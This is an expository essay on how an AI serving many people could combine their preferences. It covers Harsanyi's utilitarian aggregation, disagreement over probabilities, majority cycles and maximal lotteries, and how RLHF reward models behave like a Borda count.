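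One possible reply is that a complete future includes how a result came about as well as the result itself. "Ann gets the medicine after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it because an official picked her" are different futures, and a planner can rank the first higher without violating independence. But if Ann and Ben care only about who gets the medicine, they are both indifferent between the two futures, and the Pareto principle requires the planner to be indifferent too. In Harsanyi's framework, fairness can count only if someone has a preference for it. That may be enough in practice, since many people object to losing on an official's whim.

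A related objection is that the sum doesn't depend on how utility is distributed. In Wei's example, utilities of 5 and 1 have the same total as 3 and 3, although an egalitarian would prefer the equal distribution. A utilitarian planner would still care how money is distributed, because an extra $100 usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. But if the utilities already reflect that difference, adding them gives no further weight to equality.

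People who value equality for its own sake may also reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. Suppose Ann and Ben can each have a utility of 0.49 for sure, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Both prefer the toss, since it gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so Harsanyi's planner prefers it too. An egalitarian can reply that the planner knows in advance that the toss will leave one of them with 0, even though neither Ann nor Ben knows who it will be.

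### Utility monsters

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains vastly more utility from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. A planner that maximises the sum of utilities would give the monster everything. Russell lists this among the difficulties for a robot that serves many humans. Another is what he calls the Somalia problem, in which a household robot that gave everyone's preferences equal weight would not cook its owner's dinner, because it could do much more good for people in a country with a famine.

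Whether someone is a utility monster depends on the common scale. Relative utilitarianism excludes monsters by definition, because nobody can gain more than 1. But the same limit is why the fifth child dies under the menu-based rule. She is a utility monster on a small scale, and most people think the other four children should give something up for her because she has so much more to gain. A limit strict enough to stop Nozick's monster may also prevent a planner from responding to desperate need.

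Unequal weights would solve the Somalia problem, and Harsanyi's theorem allows them. A robot could count its owner's utility more heavily, as people do with their families. If every robot did this, however, people who could afford many robots would have more influence over the future than people who could afford none.

### Preferences for other people's suffering

Suppose a thousand people enjoy watching a man being humiliated. Each spectator gains 0.002 units of utility and the man loses 1. The spectators' gains add up to 2, so a planner that maximises total utility arranges the humiliation.

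Harsanyi's solution was to exclude malicious preferences. He already thought a planner should use people's "true" preferences, which are those they would have with full information, careful reasoning and a clear mind. But sadism, envy, resentment and malice can survive this correction, so he excluded them separately. He argued that our duty to satisfy other people's preferences comes from general goodwill towards them, and goodwill to one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. The planner still counts a malicious person's other preferences.

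Russell also proposes giving zero weight to preferences of this kind, including those based on pride and envy. In a simple version, Ann's utility is a part that concerns her own life plus k times the part of Ben's utility that concerns his life. Ann cares about Ben if k is positive and wants him to do badly if k is negative. The planner replaces any negative k with zero.

The planner may then overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose k is −2 for both Ann and Ben, and a policy would lower the part of each person's utility that concerns their own life by 0.1. Ann loses 0.1 directly but gains 0.2 from Ben's loss, and the same is true of Ben. Both want the policy, but the planner rejects it because it harms them both once the envy is removed. The planner still satisfies the Pareto principle for the corrected preferences, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to those instead of people's actual preferences.

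The economist Ng goes further and argues that social evaluation should ignore both malicious and altruistic concern for others. One argument is that counting altruism gives extra weight to people whom many others care about. Suppose a dose of medicine is worth 1 to an orphan and 1 to a child with ten relatives, each of whom gains 0.1 from the child's recovery. The planner would then favor the child with relatives, because treating that child adds 2 to total utility instead of 1. But ignoring altruism would also exclude some of the preferences that matter most to people, such as a mother's wish for her children to be safe, although the planner would still count the children's own interest in their safety.

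Either proposal requires the machine to identify the motive behind a preference. A worker who wants her manager to lose a bonus may be envious, or she may think he took credit for her work. The planner would ignore the preference if it came from envy but perhaps not if it came from the grievance, though the worker might vote and complain the same way in both cases.

### Can a sum respect different values?

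In his exchange with Gardels, Russell argued that a machine maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would not need to adopt a single set of values. He was responding to a common complaint about AI alignment, that people have no such set in common. If an action affected only Chinese people or only Americans, the machine's choice would reflect the values of the group affected. If it affected both groups and they disagreed, the machine would have to make a trade-off, as would the United Nations or any other decision-maker.

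Russell is right that the sum does not favour any particular way of life. The same formula could lead a machine to help one town build a monastery and another build a casino. But few important actions affect only one group, partly because people have preferences about how others live. If the casino distresses many people in the first town, their distress enters the sum unless the planner excludes it, and that distress isn't clearly malicious.

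Russell himself limits how much weight a value can have. If someone's deeply held religious belief required killing you, he says, your right to life should win every time. Adding utilities does not guarantee this. If a million believers each gained 0.00001 units of utility from the killing, their total gain would be 10, against the victim's loss of 1. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice might not help either, because the believers might feel no ill will and might even pity the victim. To protect the victim in every case, the designer would have to add a rule about rights that does not come from adding up preferences.

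## When people disagree about how likely the futures are

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the futures, but in practice people often disagree. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) remark in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to achieve them. More evidence may not settle these disagreements, because complete futures include many one-off events. According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), it is not clear that objective probabilities exist for one-off events such as a war or financial crisis in 2060.

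### Two people who both want to fight

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a duel. Two men have agreed to fight, though either can back down. Suppose, with slightly simplified numbers, that each man values winning at 1, losing at −2 and not fighting at 0, and gives himself an 85% chance of winning. Each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 from the duel, so both prefer to fight.

They can't both be right about their chances. If the first man wins with probability p, his expected utility is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, and the second man's is (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p. The sum is −1 whatever p is. A planner that adds their utilities with equal weights should therefore rank the duel below not fighting, but the Pareto principle requires it to rank the duel higher.

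Unequal weights could remove the conflict in this case. If the planner gave the first man more than twice the weight of the second and was certain that the first man would win, it would also favour the duel. But it would then violate the Pareto principle in other cases.

### Why no choice of weights works

Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 90% and Ben thinks it is 10%. A planner has a prize that only Ann cares about and can award it either if it rains or if a fair coin lands heads. Ann prefers the bet on rain and Ben is indifferent, so by the Pareto principle the planner must prefer it too. The planner's probability of rain must therefore be above 50%. Now suppose that only Ben cares about the prize. He prefers the bet on the coin and Ann is indifferent, so the planner's probability of rain must be below 50%.

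No probability can be both, so the planner can keep a consistent ranking only by being indifferent to one of the prizes. That means giving one person's utility no weight, which violates the Pareto principle used so far, though not a weaker version that applies only when everyone strictly prefers the same option.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved an early result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*. They assumed that a group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on its members' utilities. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that its decisions are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would be better for one member and worse for none. Any procedure for combining beliefs that meets these conditions is dictatorial, meaning that one member's probabilities always become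 the group's.

In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) studied a single group with fixed preferences. He required the planner's ranking to satisfy Savage's axioms, which yield a probability distribution and a utility function, and to respect the Pareto principle. Under weak versions of the principle, the planner has to copy one person's ranking, and under the strong version no ranking works. These results assume, roughly, that nobody's utilities or probabilities are a weighted combination of other people's. Without that assumption there can be exceptions. For example, if Ann and Ben wanted exactly the same things, a planner could average their probabilities and never overrule them both.

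Peitler and Schlag divide the proposed solutions into those that relax the planner's rationality and those that relax the Pareto principle.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The duel suggests a reason to relax the Pareto principle. The two men want opposite outcomes, but they agree to fight because they also hold opposite beliefs. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity and argued that society has no duty to respect it. Dietrich (2021) gives a political example in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*. All the citizens of a state want it to leave a union. Some want it open to the wider world and think independence will open it, while others want it isolated and think independence will isolate it. Whichever group is right, the other will get the opposite of what it wanted.

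Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the Pareto principle to options they call lotteries, where everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. The duel isn't a lottery in this sense, so the condition doesn't apply to it. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the men's agreement is not a reason to favour the duel, not that society should forbid it.

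They proved that this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with the probability weights adding up to one. The second part is surprising because the condition doesn't mention combining beliefs. The proof begins with an event that everyone thinks has a probability of one half. Everyone is then indifferent between getting x if it happens and y if it doesn't, and the reverse. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to show that society's probability for any event is a linear function of the individuals' probabilities for it.

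Dietrich objects that people can share a belief for contradictory reasons. Suppose everyone wants the United Kingdom to stay in the European Union because they think leaving will harm the economy. Some think so because they believe government advisers correctly predicted harm, and others because they believe the advisers wrongly denied it. The restricted principle treats this as real agreement. Dietrich's own version applies only when people assign the same probability to every event, so it is safer but rarely applies to real groups.

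A more basic objection is that working out people's beliefs from their choices depends on Savage's assumption that an outcome has the same value in every state, which choices can't test. If only choices are real, as some economists hold, nobody can say which agreements are spurious, and the full Pareto principle becomes more attractive. This objection has less force here because Russell's definition already treats preferences as judgements that choices reveal imperfectly.

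### Giving more weight to successful predictions

Another approach keeps the full Pareto principle but gives up fixed weights. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considered two parties, such as a couple or two countries, deciding whether to build a machine that will act for both. They must agree on a policy that specifies what the machine will do after every possible series of observations.

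*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) develops the example of a robot that divides a cake between Ann and Ben. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20, and none at 0. Ann is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Ben is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ann when it is red and to Ben when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

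A robot with fixed weights cannot follow it. Let Ann's weight be r and Ben's 1 − r. Giving Ann the cake scores 30r, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Ben scores 30(1 − r), whatever the colour. The robot therefore halves the cake if r is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives it all to whoever has more weight. Critch and Russell proved that under any fixed weights, at least one of the two expects less than 27.

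The solution comes from applying the weights before the robot sees anything. A Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of Ann's expected utility by her probabilities and Ben's by his. Each person's expectation is an average over possible observations, so Ann's utility after a red cake enters the sum multiplied by her probability of red, and Ben's by his. Once the robot has seen some observations, it should therefore act as though each person's weight were proportional to

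initial weight × the probability that person gave to those observations.

If Ann and Ben start with equal weights and the cake is red, Ann's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Ann the whole cake now scores 27 and halving it scores 20, so she gets all of it. A second observation to which Ann and Ben again assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would make the ratio 81 to 1. If they always agreed about the probabilities, their weights would never change, and the rule would be the same as Harsanyi's.

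The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule. The robot acts as though it were working out which of two packages is true, Ann's beliefs and utilities or Ben's. Critch admits that evidence about the world would not normally tell us whose desires to satisfy. He thinks people who feel they have discovered the answer to a moral question by observing the world may be doing something similar.

In 2018, Desai, Critch and Russell tested the rule in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. A simulated agent moved around a grid that represented a frozen lake. One person wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping. When moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. Each success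 multiplied the first person's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so after eight it had grown about sixfold. On a slippery lake, the agent's first move slipped. The first person had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover.

### A fair bet or a transfer of power?

Critch calls such a machine a kind of bet-settling device. Both parties know the terms and each other's beliefs, and each expects to gain. He wants to make shared machines attractive partly because two countries that can't agree on a joint system may race to build rival ones, which would leave less time to make either safe.

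However, the cake bet has the same structure as the duel. If Ann and Ben shared any probability p that the cake is red, Ann would expect 30p from the bet and Ben would expect 30(1 − p), a total of 30. Halving the cake gives a total of 40. They both prefer the bet only because they disagree about the colour, so anyone who rejects spurious unanimity as a reason for the duel should also reject it as a reason for the bet.

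There is still a case for letting two informed adults bet a cake, but much more is at stake with a machine that shapes the whole future, because each prediction affects a person's weight in all the machine's later decisions. Small differences in accuracy quickly lead to large differences in weight. Suppose one person gives rain a 60% chance every day, another gives it 50%, and it rains on 60% of days. After 100 days, the better forecaster has about 7.5 times the other's weight. After 1,000 days, the ratio is more than 500 million to 1, so the second person's interests count for almost nothing.

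The agreement may also be hard to reach or maintain. Critch's result assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Ann might suspect that Ben had seen something she hadn't and want to learn from him before betting. People may also gain by misreporting their beliefs. Desai and colleagues found that the losing party's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned away from that party's goal, and noted that losers may be tempted to stop cooperating. The policy that serves only one party is also Pareto-optimal, so Critch's result does not determine fair starting weights.

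The shifting weights are a reasonable contract between a few partners who can refuse the deal. They are closer to a transfer of power when a machine serves everyone, because most people would never have agreed to the bet, and children and future generations could not have.

### Pooling the probabilities first

A planner could instead combine everyone's probabilities into one set and use it to calculate the weighted sum of utilities. The theorem of Gilboa and colleagues supports linear pooling, which takes a weighted average. But linear pooling can conflict with Bayes' rule, as Dietrich shows with another version of the duel. The first man values winning at 1 and dying at −5, while the second values winning at 1 and dying at 0. Their average utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. Three situations are possible:

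| | First man is stronger | Second man is stronger | Second man has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probability | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probability | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The first man wins only if he is stronger. Everyone then learns that the second man has no better weapon. If the planner updates the averages by Bayes' rule, the chance that the first man wins becomes 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and the duel's expected utility is about 0.08. If each man updates first and the planner averages their new beliefs, the chance is 0.72 and the duel's expected utility is −0.19. So with the same information, the planner favours the duel if it averages before updating and opposes it if it averages after. A machine with this problem could not keep to its plans, and someone could exploit it through a series of bets.

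Geometric pooling avoids this. With equal weights, the planner multiplies the two men's probabilities for each situation, takes the square root, and rescales the results so they add up to one. The first man's chance after the news is about 0.80, whichever step comes first. Dietrich proved that, with at least three possible states, only rules that combine utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically satisfy Bayes' rule, continuity and his minimal Pareto principle.

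But geometric pooling depends on how the planner divides up the possibilities. Before the news, it gives the first man a 50.4% chance of winning. If the planner merges the two situations in which he loses, his chance becomes 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. Linear pooling gives 50% both times. Geometric pooling also lets one person veto a possibility by assigning it zero probability, because the pooled probability is then zero and no later evidence can raise it.

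### When people give a range of probabilities

Many people would not give an exact probability of war in 2060, but might say that it lies between 20% and 30%. They might then judge one policy at least as good as another only if it does at least as well at every probability in that range, and reserve judgement if neither policy does. In 2016 Danan and colleagues showed that a planner can then respect everyone's preferences if at least one probability lies in everyone's range.

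Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, found that this solution is fragile if people can consider some probabilities more plausible than others. Unless everyone finds the same probability distribution most plausible, a planner that follows the Pareto principle has to ignore someone, even if people's beliefs are nearly the same.

Agreement can be spurious even when people have the same range of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which a reform gives one politician a utility of 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives another the reverse. The status quo gives both 0. Both think the probability of A is between 0.2 and 0.8. The first politician expects 10 from the reform if the probability is 0.8, and the second expects 10 if it is 0.2, so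 neither will say the status quo is at least as good. It seems natural that society shouldn't say so either. But the reform's total utility is −40 in both states, so a planner who weights them equally must prefer the status quo. Kurata and Nakamura proved that respecting this kind of shared reservation generally forces the planner to adopt one person's utilities.

They then limited the requirement to cases where people want the same outcomes. Suppose both politicians get 30 in state A and −70 in state B, so the reform is worthwhile only if A has a probability of at least 0.7. One thinks the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the other between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither will say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. An earlier rule would let society settle on 0.8 alone and adopt the reform. Kurata and Nakamura's rule requires that, whichever plausible probability we pick from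 each person, society's range includes some weighted average of them. If we pick 0.6 and 0.3, society's range must include a value between the two, which is below 0.7, so society can't endorse the reform. The drawback is that society's range may be wide, so the planner will often have to reserve judgement too.

### Using the machine's own probabilities

The remaining option is for the machine to take only utilities from people and use its own probabilities. Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato have proposed Pareto conditions that lead to a sum of utilities but don't determine the planner's beliefs. This option treats the likelihood of a war as a question of evidence, separate from the ethical question of how much each person should count. It also means people don't lose influence by making bad predictions.

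Pooling respects people's beliefs, but it can lead to worse decisions if the machine's information is good. The patient in the earlier example gave her treatment a 90% chance of working, while the machine had good evidence that the chance was 10%. Averaging the two would give 50%, which would make the treatment look exactly as good as doing nothing, although it is much worse by the machine's estimate.

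But this option lets the machine overrule everyone at once. It would rank the duel below not fighting even though both men want to fight, and because it expects different results than people do, it might reject a reform that every citizen supports. Whoever trains the machine could also influence its decisions by changing its forecasts, without changing anyone's utilities. People can check its weather and medical forecasts against what happens, but they can't check its forecast of a war in 2060 that way before it acts.

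## Combining rankings by majority comparison

To add people's utilities, a machine must decide how much one person's gain counts against another's loss, whichever probabilities it uses. If nobody can make that comparison, the machine can still count how many people prefer one option to another.

### Majorities that form a circle

Suppose 100 people have to choose among three plans for their country. From best to worst, 25 of them rank the plans A, B, C, 40 rank them B, C, A, and 35 rank them C, A, B. Then 60 people prefer A to B, 65 prefer B to C, and 75 prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is transitive, so whichever plan the machine picks, a majority would rather have a different one.

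The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. An option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote is called a Condorcet winner, and there is none here.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, people may rank them in any order, and the aggregation rule always produces a complete and transitive ranking. Suppose also that the rule satisfies the Pareto principle, and that the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always become the group's.

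As Brandl and Brandt (2017) recount in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, a version of Arrow's theorem still holds when people rank lotteries over four or more options and both their rankings and the group's must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Normalised sums of utilities avoid dictatorship only by letting preferences about other options affect how the group compares two options. Brandl and Brandt show that a rule treating everyone alike can meet Arrow's conditions under these axioms only if each person merely sorts the options into good and bad. The group can then rank the options by how many people approve of each.

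### The lottery that no other beats

In 1984 Peter Fishburn developed an idea that Germain Kreweras had proposed in 1965, which is to let the group choose a lottery over the options. To compare two lotteries p and q, we draw one plan from each, separately, and see how the vote between the two plans would go. Let M(x, y) be the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. In the example, M(A, B) = 20, M(B, C) = 30 and M(C, A) = 50. The expected majority margin of p over q is

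Σ p(x) q(y) M(x, y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of plans. A maximal lottery is one whose expected margin is never negative, whatever lottery we compare it with.

Let a, b and c be the probabilities that a maximal lottery gives to A, B and C. We only need to compare the lottery with each plan chosen for certain, because its margin over a mixture is an average of its margins over the plans in the mixture.

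- Compared with A, the margin is 50c − 20b, so c must be at least 0.4b.
- Compared with B, the margin is 20a − 30c, so a must be at least 1.5c.
- Compared with C, the margin is 30b − 50a, so b must be at least 5a/3.

Together, these give b ≥ 5a/3 ≥ 2.5c ≥ b, which is possible only if all of them are equal, so b = 2.5c and a = 1.5c. Since the probabilities add up to one, the maximal lottery is 30% A, 50% B and 20% C. B gets the largest share because the only plan that beats it is A, which wins by a small margin and loses heavily to C.

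A maximal lottery always exists. We can treat the comparison as a game in which two players each secretly name a plan, and the player whose plan the majority prefers takes points from the other equal to the majority margin. This is like rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. A theorem that von Neumann proved in 1928 guarantees that each player has a way of randomising that does not lose on average, and this is a maximal lottery.

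If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery selects it with certainty, so it randomizes only when there isn't one. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that majority cycles are possible but probably not widespread. But cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. In one set of simulations with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% with fifty. A machine choosing among complete futures would have far more than fifty options, so it might encounter cycles often.

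Brandl and colleagues concede that many people would object to choosing a US president by lottery. They think lotteries are better suited to groups that decide often, such as coworkers choosing where to have lunch, because good and bad draws even out over time. If a machine chooses the whole future with a single draw, there are no later draws to even it out.

### Merged groups and near-copies

Two conditions distinguish maximal lotteries from other rules. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Composition-consistency applies to options that everyone ranks next to each other, such as two versions of plan B that differ only in a minor detail. Adding a version of B should not change the probability of A or C, and B's probability should be divided among its versions in the proportions people would choose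 if those versions were the only options. Without these conditions, an organiser could change the result by dividing up the voters or by adding versions of an option.

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda advocated in the eighteenth century, gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. It satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. In the example, C wins with 110 points. If someone adds a copy of B that everyone ranks just below the original, B wins easily, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

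| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points | 85 | 105 | 110 |
| Borda points with a copy of B on the list | 145 | 205 | 145 |
| Maximal lottery, with or without the copy | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Brandl and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule satisfies both conditions, and that choosing maximal lotteries is the only randomized rule that does. Their proof assumes that the rule treats voters alike, responds continuously to changes in the electorate, respects a unanimous preference between two options and almost always produces a single lottery. They describe the result as one way to settle a dispute between Borda and Condorcet, since maximal lotteries combine the consistency of Borda's count with Condorcet's requirement that a Condorcet winner be chosen.

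The original theorem concerned the fraction of voters with each ranking. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended it to any finite number of voters and noted that the maximal lottery is always unique when that number is odd. Their theorem requires an unlimited supply of possible options. If the supply is finite and contains at least four options, other rules can also satisfy the conditions.

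### A group without a utility function

If we rank lotteries by expected majority margin, the group's preferences violate transitivity, because the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They also violate independence, which requires a group that prefers A to B to prefer an even chance of A and C to an even chance of B and C. If we draw a plan from each of these lotteries, the four equally likely contests are A against B, A against C, C against B, and C against itself. Their margins are 20, −50, −30 and 0, which average −15, so the group prefers the even chance of B and C.

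No utility function can represent such preferences. The planner in Harsanyi's theorem maximises expected utility, but a machine that follows majority comparison has no score for each future to maximise, only scores for pairs of futures.

Brandl and Brandt find this acceptable. When all the mixtures are available, there is always a lottery that no other beats, even if the ranking is circular, so transitivity isn't needed to guarantee a best option. They proved that if we drop transitivity and independence and keep some milder conditions, comparison by expected majority margin is the only rule that treats everyone alike and satisfies Arrow's other requirements. They also argue that a group choosing from all the mixtures at once would avoid the money pump, because it would pick the maximal lottery and have no reason to trade it away.

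This answer works only until the draw. If the lottery selects B, 60 of the 100 people would prefer A. If the machine then switches to A, 75 would prefer C. The machine therefore has to stick to the result, even though a majority will always want to change it.

The theorem also makes the crude assumption that a person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give her the better result when we draw once from each. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C must then prefer a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C to B for certain. The woman in the earlier example about reform would refuse that gamble because she wanted at least a 70% chance of A, and so would her neighbour, who wanted 90%. The rule treats them as identical because it ignores how much is at stake for each of them.

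### How language models learn from comparisons

Companies that train language models already combine many people's preferences, usually without choosing an aggregation rule explicitly. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to a prompt and have to pick one. Developers pool these choices and fit a reward model, which gives each answer x a score r(x), using the Bradley–Terry formula:

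P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

They then train the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

This formula treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if people really do disagree, the method behaves like a Borda count. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate against a randomly drawn rival equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the scores rank the answers by actual win rate, which is the Borda order. If A, B and C were answers to a prompt, C would win 55% of its comparisons, B 52.5% and A 42.5%. C would get the highest score, although 65 of the 100 people prefer B to C.

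The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can score each answer independently. Real training differs in several ways. Some developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, which leads to a different rule that counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. Real reward models also use the same parameters to score every answer, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that simple reward models of this kind can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers. This violates the Pareto principle, which the Borda count satisfies.

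The Borda count's weakness with copies matters here because a language model can express the same answer in many slightly different ways, so the scores may depend on how many paraphrases of each answer were sampled. One remedy gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone must then decide how to measure closeness. Maximal lotteries are immune to exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change them, no matter how similar they are.

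### Training a model to produce a maximal lottery

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, so its output is a lottery. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues proposed training the model so that this lottery is maximal. They proved that the maximal lottery is the target of an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, provided that people who find two answers equally good pick between them at random. The method uses no reward scores. It trains the model to maximize the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer to one from whichever rival model does best against it.

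The researchers tested this on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, which had to name its favourite colour. They simulated voters and drew 2,048 comparisons from them for each test. In one population, two-fifths of the voters ranked red first, green second and blue last, and three-fifths ranked blue first, red second and green last. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red has the higher Borda score, with seven points to blue's six for every five voters. The standard method produced a model that almost always answered red, while the model trained towards a maximal lottery almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, the standard method switched to blue, although no voter had changed how they ranked red and blue.

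They also tried a population split equally among three rankings that form a cycle. The standard method gave green every time. The other model gave each colour about a third of the time.

These experiments confirm that both methods behave as the theory predicts with three possible answers and simulated voters. They don't show that people would prefer the resulting model in ordinary use. Maura-Rivero and colleagues question whether picking between pairs of sentences reveals what someone prefers, and note that a good answer in a comedy show may be a bad one at work.

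In their survey, Halpern and colleagues judge the rules by how much total utility each could lose. This requires putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, although the rules themselves use only comparisons. People choose more consistently when the gap in utility between two answers is larger, and a number η measures how sharply their choices respond to the gap. Halpern and colleagues measure the loss by the worst-case ratio of the highest possible total utility to the total that a rule achieves. When η is large, this ratio is about η/2 for the maximal lottery, and no rule that gets one anonymous comparison from each person has a better guarantee. For the Borda winner, the ratio is at least about η and might grow as fast as η².

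Even the best rule can lose a great deal, because comparisons reveal little about how much people care. If people split evenly between two answers, everyone may be indifferent, or two camps may have strong opposing preferences. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can distinguish these cases under fairly mild conditions. Halpern and colleagues conclude that developers who train on human feedback make design choices about whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers, and that the usual method hides those choices inside a statistical procedure.

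### What 51 people can do to 49

Thomas Cederborg objects to every rule that always selects a Condorcet winner. Suppose 51 of 100 people mildly want the other 49 to suffer, and a machine can arrange it. If all 51 rank that future first, it beats every alternative by at least 51 to 49, so it is the Condorcet winner. These rules would therefore select it, even if the minority would give up almost anything to prevent it.

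Allowing lotteries does not protect the minority. The harmful future has an expected majority margin of 2s against a lottery that spares the minority with probability s, and this margin is positive unless s is zero. The maximal lottery therefore assigns probability 1 to the harmful future. If the machine instead picked one person at random and followed her ranking, the minority would have a 49% chance of being spared, but that rule is not composition-consistent.

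A weighted sum would protect the minority in this case. If each member of the majority gains 0.01 and each member of the minority loses 1, the total gain is 0.51 and the total loss is 49. The sum fails when enough people each gain a little, as with the thousand spectators, but majority comparison fails whenever those who gain outnumber those who lose.

Excluding malicious preferences, as Harsanyi proposed, would not always help. The majority may simply prefer a future in which they are slightly richer because the machine has taken everything from the other 49. Courts, constitutions and the difficulty of carrying out such a plan hinder this in existing democracies. A very capable machine that searched all possible futures for the majority's favourite could find plans that no politician would think of. Its designers would therefore have to build in similar protections separately.

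### Lotteries that everyone accepts

Another way to protect minorities is to give everyone a veto. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) suppose each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and accepts a lottery if its expected utility reaches their personal threshold. A natural threshold is the person's utility for what would happen otherwise. The machine isn't given the utilities or thresholds. It can only propose lotteries to people and record whether they accept. The method doesn't require comparing utilities between people, and unlike majority comparison, it takes into account each person's attitude to risk.

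A lottery can succeed where every single option fails. In one of their examples, three people have these utilities:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Person 2 rejects option 1, person 3 rejects option 2, and person 1 rejects option 3. But everyone accepts a lottery that gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15%, because its expected utilities for persons 1, 2 and 3 are 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32.

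Sometimes no lottery can meet everyone's demands. If one person insists on at least a 60% chance of option A and another insists on at least a 60% chance of option B, the probabilities would have to add up to at least 120%.

The machine can find out what a person will accept by mixing an option she accepts with one she rejects in a lottery and adjusting the probabilities until it finds the point where her answer changes. A few such points determine all her answers, because expected utility changes at a constant rate as the probabilities change. With m options, the number of questions per person grows in proportion to m × log(1/ε), where ε is the smallest difference in utility or threshold the machine must detect. Without a limit on precision, no finite number of questions would always be enough.

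The machine can avoid studying everyone so closely by proposing a lottery, asking people one by one whether they accept it, and working out someone's exact requirements only after she rejects it. It then proposes a lottery that satisfies everyone it has studied so far. Choo and colleagues also give a randomised version, which on average needs to study only a tiny fraction of the people when they greatly outnumber the options. However, any method that is always right must ask more questions as the group grows, at least in proportion to its size, which would be a heavy burden if the group were all of humanity.

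If no acceptable lottery exists, there is always a group of at most m people whose demands conflict, and the algorithms can identify such a group without further questions. Choo and colleagues suggest adding better options at that point instead of continuing to search. They also proved that the alternative of finding the lottery that the most people accept is NP-hard, even when all utilities and thresholds are known, so no known method does this efficiently in all cases.

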